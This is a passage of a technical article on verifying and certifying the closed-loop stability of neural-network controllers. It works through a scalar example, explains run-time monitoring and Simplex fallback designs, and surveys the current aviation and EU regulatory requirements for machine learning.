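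The certificate should therefore include a cryptographic hash of the deployed files, a short code that changes if even one bit changes. The verified computation should run from the raw sensor reading to the command that the actuator receives. Replaying recorded measurements through both versions would expose the missing division. Measuring code coverage, the share of a program that the tests execute, would not help. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that a single test input can reach 100% coverage of a neural network. They also describe a European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) objective that requires applicants to document every transformation between training and operation and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour.

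Rounding is one such transformation. Most proofs treat weights and states as exact real numbers, but a processor keeps only about 16 significant digits in double precision and 7 in single precision, so the order of operations can affect the result. In single precision, 100,000,000 + 1 - 100,000,000 gives 0 if the processor works from left to right and 1 if it does the subtraction first. Two chips that add a neuron's inputs in different orders can therefore return different actions from identical weights.

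An error in the seventh digit rarely matters in a loop with a reasonable margin, but coarser rounding can make a claim false. If the scalar policy has an 8-bit output covering -1 to 1, its commands come in steps of 0.0078. Any state smaller than about 0.0056 produces a command that rounds to zero. The state then grows by a factor of 1.2 per step until it leaves that interval, so the loop never converges to zero. By treating the rounding as a disturbance of at most 0.0039, an engineer can still prove that the state settles within 0.0078 of zero.

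Verifiers round too. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited this to find images that a network misclassified even though a supposedly exact verifier had declared the network robust around them. There are several remedies:

- The verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that its own errors only make the result more conservative.
- The engineer can bound the difference between the ideal and the deployed action over the whole region and add it to the certified disturbances.
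- For a network that uses only integers, a solver can model the deployed arithmetic exactly, although this usually takes much longer.

If none of these is in place, a claim that passes by a billionth deserves no confidence.

### The model and the plant

To check the model, the reviewer needs recordings that nobody used to build it. For the scalar loop, the residual at each step is

r(t) = x(t+1) - 1.2 x(t) - u(t).

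Residuals that exceed the certified limits are an obvious failure, but the pattern of the residuals can also show that the model has the wrong form. For example, if b = 1 and the model omits a one-step delay, the residual is u(t-1) - u(t), which is large when the command changes and zero when it holds steady. Wind would not produce residuals that follow the command in this way.

A model error can also go undetected in recordings from normal operation. Under u = -0.7x, a plant with a growth factor of 1.9 and b = 2 behaves the same as the nominal plant, because 1.9 - 2 × 0.7 is also 0.5, so the residuals are zero in both cases. If a retrained policy later uses u = -0.4x, the model predicts a factor of 0.8, but the real factor is 1.1 and the loop diverges. Adding a small known signal to the command makes it possible to tell the two plants apart, because the response to that signal depends only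 on b.

A more demanding test changes the loop on a rig where a failure does no harm. Raising the policy's gain by half should make the nominal loop's state shrink to 15% of its previous value at each step. If the plant has the overlooked delay, the state will instead oscillate with slowly growing amplitude.

### Continuous plants and time steps

Most physical plants change continuously, while many proofs use a model that jumps from one time step to the next. Suppose the real plant behind the scalar loop is

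dx/dt = 0.2 x + b u,

and the policy reads the state once a second and holds its action until the next reading. Euler's method, the simplest way to discretise an equation, assumes that the rate of change at the start of a step lasts for the whole step. It gives the familiar x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + b u(t). Solving the equation exactly gives

x(t+1) = 1.221 x(t) + 1.107 b u(t).

With u = -0.7x and b = 3, each step multiplies the state by -0.9 in the Euler model and by -1.10 in the exact one. A proof could therefore correctly show that the Euler model is stable for b = 3 even though the plant is unstable.

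For a linear plant, the exact formula leaves no discretisation error. For a nonlinear plant, the reviewer should check that the proof bounds this error and treats it as a disturbance. With Euler's method, the error in one step is at most half the square of the step length times the largest second derivative of the state during the step. The pendulum certificate of Junnarkar and colleagues covers an Euler model with steps of 0.01 seconds. In that model, applying full torque to an upright pendulum at rest leaves the angle unchanged for one step, while the real pendulum would move by about 0.001 radians. They discretised the policy in the same way, so using a different step length in the deployed code would change the policy.

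A discrete-time proof also covers the state only at the end of each step. If the state must never enter a forbidden range, the engineer has to bound it during each step too. Certifying a policy in continuous time and then running it in steps is a mistake, because the policy can become unstable. With b = 1, the policy u = -kx stabilizes the plant above in continuous time for every k above 0.2, but if the controller reads the state once per second, k must also stay below about 2.

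### States that the proof leaves out

Many verifiers exclude a small region around the target. An instability inside it would appear in operation as a small oscillation that never dies out, which may be harmless or may wear out a gearbox. The developer should state the region's size in physical units and supply one of the two extra proofs described earlier, either for the linearised loop or for a slightly larger set that the state cannot leave. If the proof is for the larger set, the application has to tolerate movement throughout that set.

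The reviewer has to check that the starting states in real operating logs lie inside the certified region. Checking each variable separately against its limit can miss states outside the region. For example, if the region is an ellipse aligned with the angle and velocity axes, a pendulum at 80% of its largest certified angle and 80% of its largest certified velocity lies outside it, because 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28, which is more than 1. If the policy has memory, the starting state also includes variables that don't appear in the logs, such as the values its memory holds when an operator switches it on or another controller hands over to it.

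The box that a verifier searches can also be too small. Junnarkar and colleagues set their box by sampling states in the level set, taking the extremes and adding a small margin. Sampling can miss a thin corner of the level set, which the verifier would then never examine. Requiring the next state to stay in the box, as Li and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

### Rechecking the proof

Finding a proof can take hours of computing, but checking one is often much easier. For a certificate from a semidefinite program, the developer can give the reviewer the Lyapunov matrix and the multipliers. Numerical solvers stop when the certificate's inequalities hold to within a small tolerance, so these values may violate them slightly. The reviewer can convert the values to exact fractions and test the inequalities without rounding.

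For bound propagation, the equivalent is a list of the boxes into which the verifier divided the region, with the line slopes it used in each. A short independent program can recompute the bounds in one pass and confirm that the boxes cover the whole region. Since 2022 the verifier Marabou has been able to write out proofs for a separate program to check. If the developer can supply only the verifier's result, without a proof, the next best option is to run another tool. The second tool should not share its core with the first, since two programs built on the same bounding library may contain the same error.

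The claim given to the verifier may also be wrong. Verification conditions often have the form "if the state is in the region, then V falls". If a typing error makes the region empty, the condition holds for every state, and the tool correctly returns "verified" without showing anything about the loop. To detect this, a reviewer can submit a loop known to be unstable, such as the scalar loop with u = +0.7x. If the verifier passes that loop too, the specification is wrong.

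### Changes that void a certificate

A certificate applies to one policy, one model and one uncertainty set. The table shows how a certificate for b between 0.5 and 1.5 can stop applying to the scalar loop after ordinary changes.

| Change | Effect in the scalar loop | What the engineer has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | A new policy u = -0.4x has a nominal factor of 0.8, but at b = 0.5 the factor is 1 and the state no longer converges | The proof, and any recordings that depend on where the policy takes the plant |
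| New sensor | A sensor that averages the last two readings lowers the upper stable limit on b from 3.14 to 2.86 | The sensor model and the proof |
| Wear | A motor that loses 2% of its strength each month leaves the certified range after about 34 months, and the loop becomes unstable after about 62 | Regular measurements of b, and a repair or a new proof before it reaches 0.5 |
| New payload | If strength is inversely proportional to mass, tripling the mass gives b = 0.33, which is outside the certificate but still stable | The parameter ranges and the proof |
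| Slower processor | For the continuous plant above, reading the state every two seconds instead of every second lowers the upper limit on b from 2.87 to 1.45 | The discretised model, the delay and the proof |

Voiding a certificate removes the reason for believing that the loop is stable, but it doesn't make the loop unstable. Engineers can avoid some repeat work by certifying the loop for the full range of payloads and motor strengths at the start, though this makes the proof harder. Software changes also call for rechecking. Under EASA's guidance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, any change to the platform that runs a network requires an analysis of which assurance objectives to reassess, and an earlier approval doesn't automatically carry over.

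### Monitoring in operation

Some of these changes happen gradually or without anyone's knowledge, so the machine itself has to watch for them. The residual used to check the model can also serve as a monitor. If the certificate allows b between 0.5 and 1.5 and disturbances of at most 0.1, every residual should satisfy

|r(t)| ≤ 0.5 |u(t)| + 0.1.

If the measurements are exact, a larger residual proves that conditions have left the certified set. With a sensor error of up to 0.1, the monitor has to allow another 0.22 in the residual to avoid false alarms.

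A small residual doesn't prove that conditions are still inside the set. Suppose the motor's strength falls to 0.2, which makes the loop unstable. The residual is 0.56|x| and the limit is 0.35|x| + 0.1, so a monitor with exact measurements raises no alarm until |x| reaches 0.48. That is early enough in this example, but an engineer has to do the calculation for each fault. Adding a small test signal to the command would reveal the weak motor sooner, but it would also disturb the loop.

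Engineers could also compare the plant with a loop they already trust. Zenati and colleagues calculate in advance how far the output of an uncertain loop with a neural policy can stray from that of a reference loop started in the same state. They applied the method to a robot arm and to a simulated Apollo lander. An onboard computer could run the reference loop in parallel and monitor the difference between the two outputs. The published bounds are relative to the total size of the outputs over a whole run, so an engineer would first have to convert them into a limit for each moment.

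### Switching to a simpler controller

An alarm is useful only if something safe can take over. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s, originally so that engineers could upgrade control software while it was running. Normally, a complex controller that nobody has fully verified drives the plant. The architecture adds a simple controller with a stability proof and a small program that decides which of the two controls the plant.

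The decision rests on a set R of states that the backup controller keeps invariant under every permitted disturbance and from which it can recover. At each step, the program lets the complex controller's action through only if

the next state lies in R for every permitted disturbance and plant.

Otherwise the backup controller acts. If the plant starts in R, the backup can take over at any time, however bad the complex controller's proposals are.

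Checking only that the current state lies in R is not enough. Suppose the scalar loop's actuator is limited to 1, disturbances are at most 0.1, and the backup is u = -0.7x. R is then the interval from -4.5 to 4.5. At x = 4.2, a learned policy proposes u = 0. A monitor that checks only the current state allows this action because 4.2 is inside R, and the next state is 5.04 even without a disturbance. The backup then applies the largest input the actuator allows, but the state still rises to 5.048 and never returns. Under the correct rule, the program rejects the proposal at x = 4.2, and the backup brings the state to 4.04.

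The limit is stricter if the switch takes one step to act, because the learned policy could push at full force in the wrong direction during that step. The program then has to trigger the switch while the state is within 2.83 of the target, because one step later the distance could be 1.2 × 2.83 + 1 + 0.1, or about 4.5.

The backup's proof must also cover the conditions that triggered the switch. If the motor's strength b has dropped to 0.2, u = -0.7x can't stabilise the loop. A backup of u = -2x would stabilise it for b between 0.1 and 1.1, but the loop would diverge if the monitor misclassified a motor with b above 1.1 as weak.

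Switching back and forth between a policy and its backup can also make the loop unstable, even if each is stable on its own. In the scalar loop with one step of delay and b = 1, the policy u(t) = -0.98 x(t-1) is stable, and so is a gentler backup, u(t) = -0.35 x(t-1). If the backup repeatedly acts for one step and the first policy for the next three, the loop behaves like the earlier one whose actuator strength cycled between 0.5 and 1.4, and the state grows by about 4.5% per cycle. The rule about R would still keep the state inside R, but a plant that swings between the edges of R is poorly controlled.

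A single Lyapunov function that decreases under both the learned policy and the backup rules out instability caused by switching between them. Without one, engineers make the backup keep control for a minimum time. Suppose each policy has its own Lyapunov function, and at each switch the new function's value is at most 10 times the old one's. Switching to the backup and back can then increase the value by a factor of up to 100. If the backup's function falls by 30% at each step, 13 steps reduce it by a factor of about 103, so keeping the backup in control for at least 13 steps more than cancels the increase. This assumes that the learned policy's function never rises while that policy is in control.

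Later designs relax parts of the original scheme. Neural Simplex, published in 2020, retrains the learned policy after a switch and defines when the policy may resume control. Black-box Simplex, from 2022, checks at each step that a complete sequence of backup commands leads to safety and keeps the last sequence that passed, so the backup doesn't need a proof in advance. ASTM International's standard F3269 covers this kind of run-time protection in uncrewed aircraft.

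### What authorities ask for

Regulators of machine learning mostly ask for evidence of robustness, which a developer can provide through testing, rather than proof that the closed loop is stable. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists requirements definition, verification and validation, robustness testing, performance monitoring and configuration control, but not a stability proof. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's guidance calls for quantifiable bounds on how well a model generalises, and that EASA is exploring formal methods as an acceptable means of compliance. A proof can therefore count as evidence but is not required. The stability margins usual in flight control come from separate rules, which apply to the whole loop.

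These rules are still unfinished. EASA published its first proposed regulation on trustworthy AI in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that comments had closed in March and the agency's responses were still pending. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's technical guidance first covered reinforcement learning in the third issue of its concept paper, released as a proposal with comments due by 12 August (EASA, 2026).

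The industry standard is also a draft. SAE International calls it ARP6983, and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation electronics standards, calls it ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, describes a first issue that covers only networks trained by supervised learning and not changed after deployment. The first issue also excludes the two most critical of aviation's assurance levels, A and B, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. Reinforcement learning is left to a second issue. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The publication target was then June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, now lists 31 December 2026 for the standard and 30 June 2027 for a separate report on what reinforcement learning would require.

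The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) is closer to verification methods, since it covers the use of formal methods to assess neural networks. It uses "stability" to mean that a network's output stays the same while its input varies over some range. A control loop can diverge even if its policy has that property, as the policy u = 0 showed. The standard also covers reachability, which concerns a network's behaviour over several steps in its environment, but a proof over a limited number of steps doesn't establish that the loop is stable.

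Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the article lists backup and fail-safe plans, which would include a Simplex design, as ways to achieve this. It does not require a stability proof. Its term "feedback loops" refers to systems that learn from their own biased outputs. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *The National Law Review* reported in July that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws. Article 15 applies to aircraft only through aviation rules, and EASA describes its proposed regulation as a response to the part of the Act that contains the article.

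The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works through individual applications instead of writing general rules first. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, has taken one neural network part of the way through this process. The compact network recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing a slower algorithm, and does not control anything. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that Collins deliberately chose a function at level D, the second lowest, with a pilot always making the decision. The FAA and Collins agreed on how to show that the network meets the existing airworthiness requirements, using descriptions of its operating conditions, training data and test results. Because the pilot can ignore a bad recommendation, they did not have to settle how to show that a learned policy keeps an aircraft stable.
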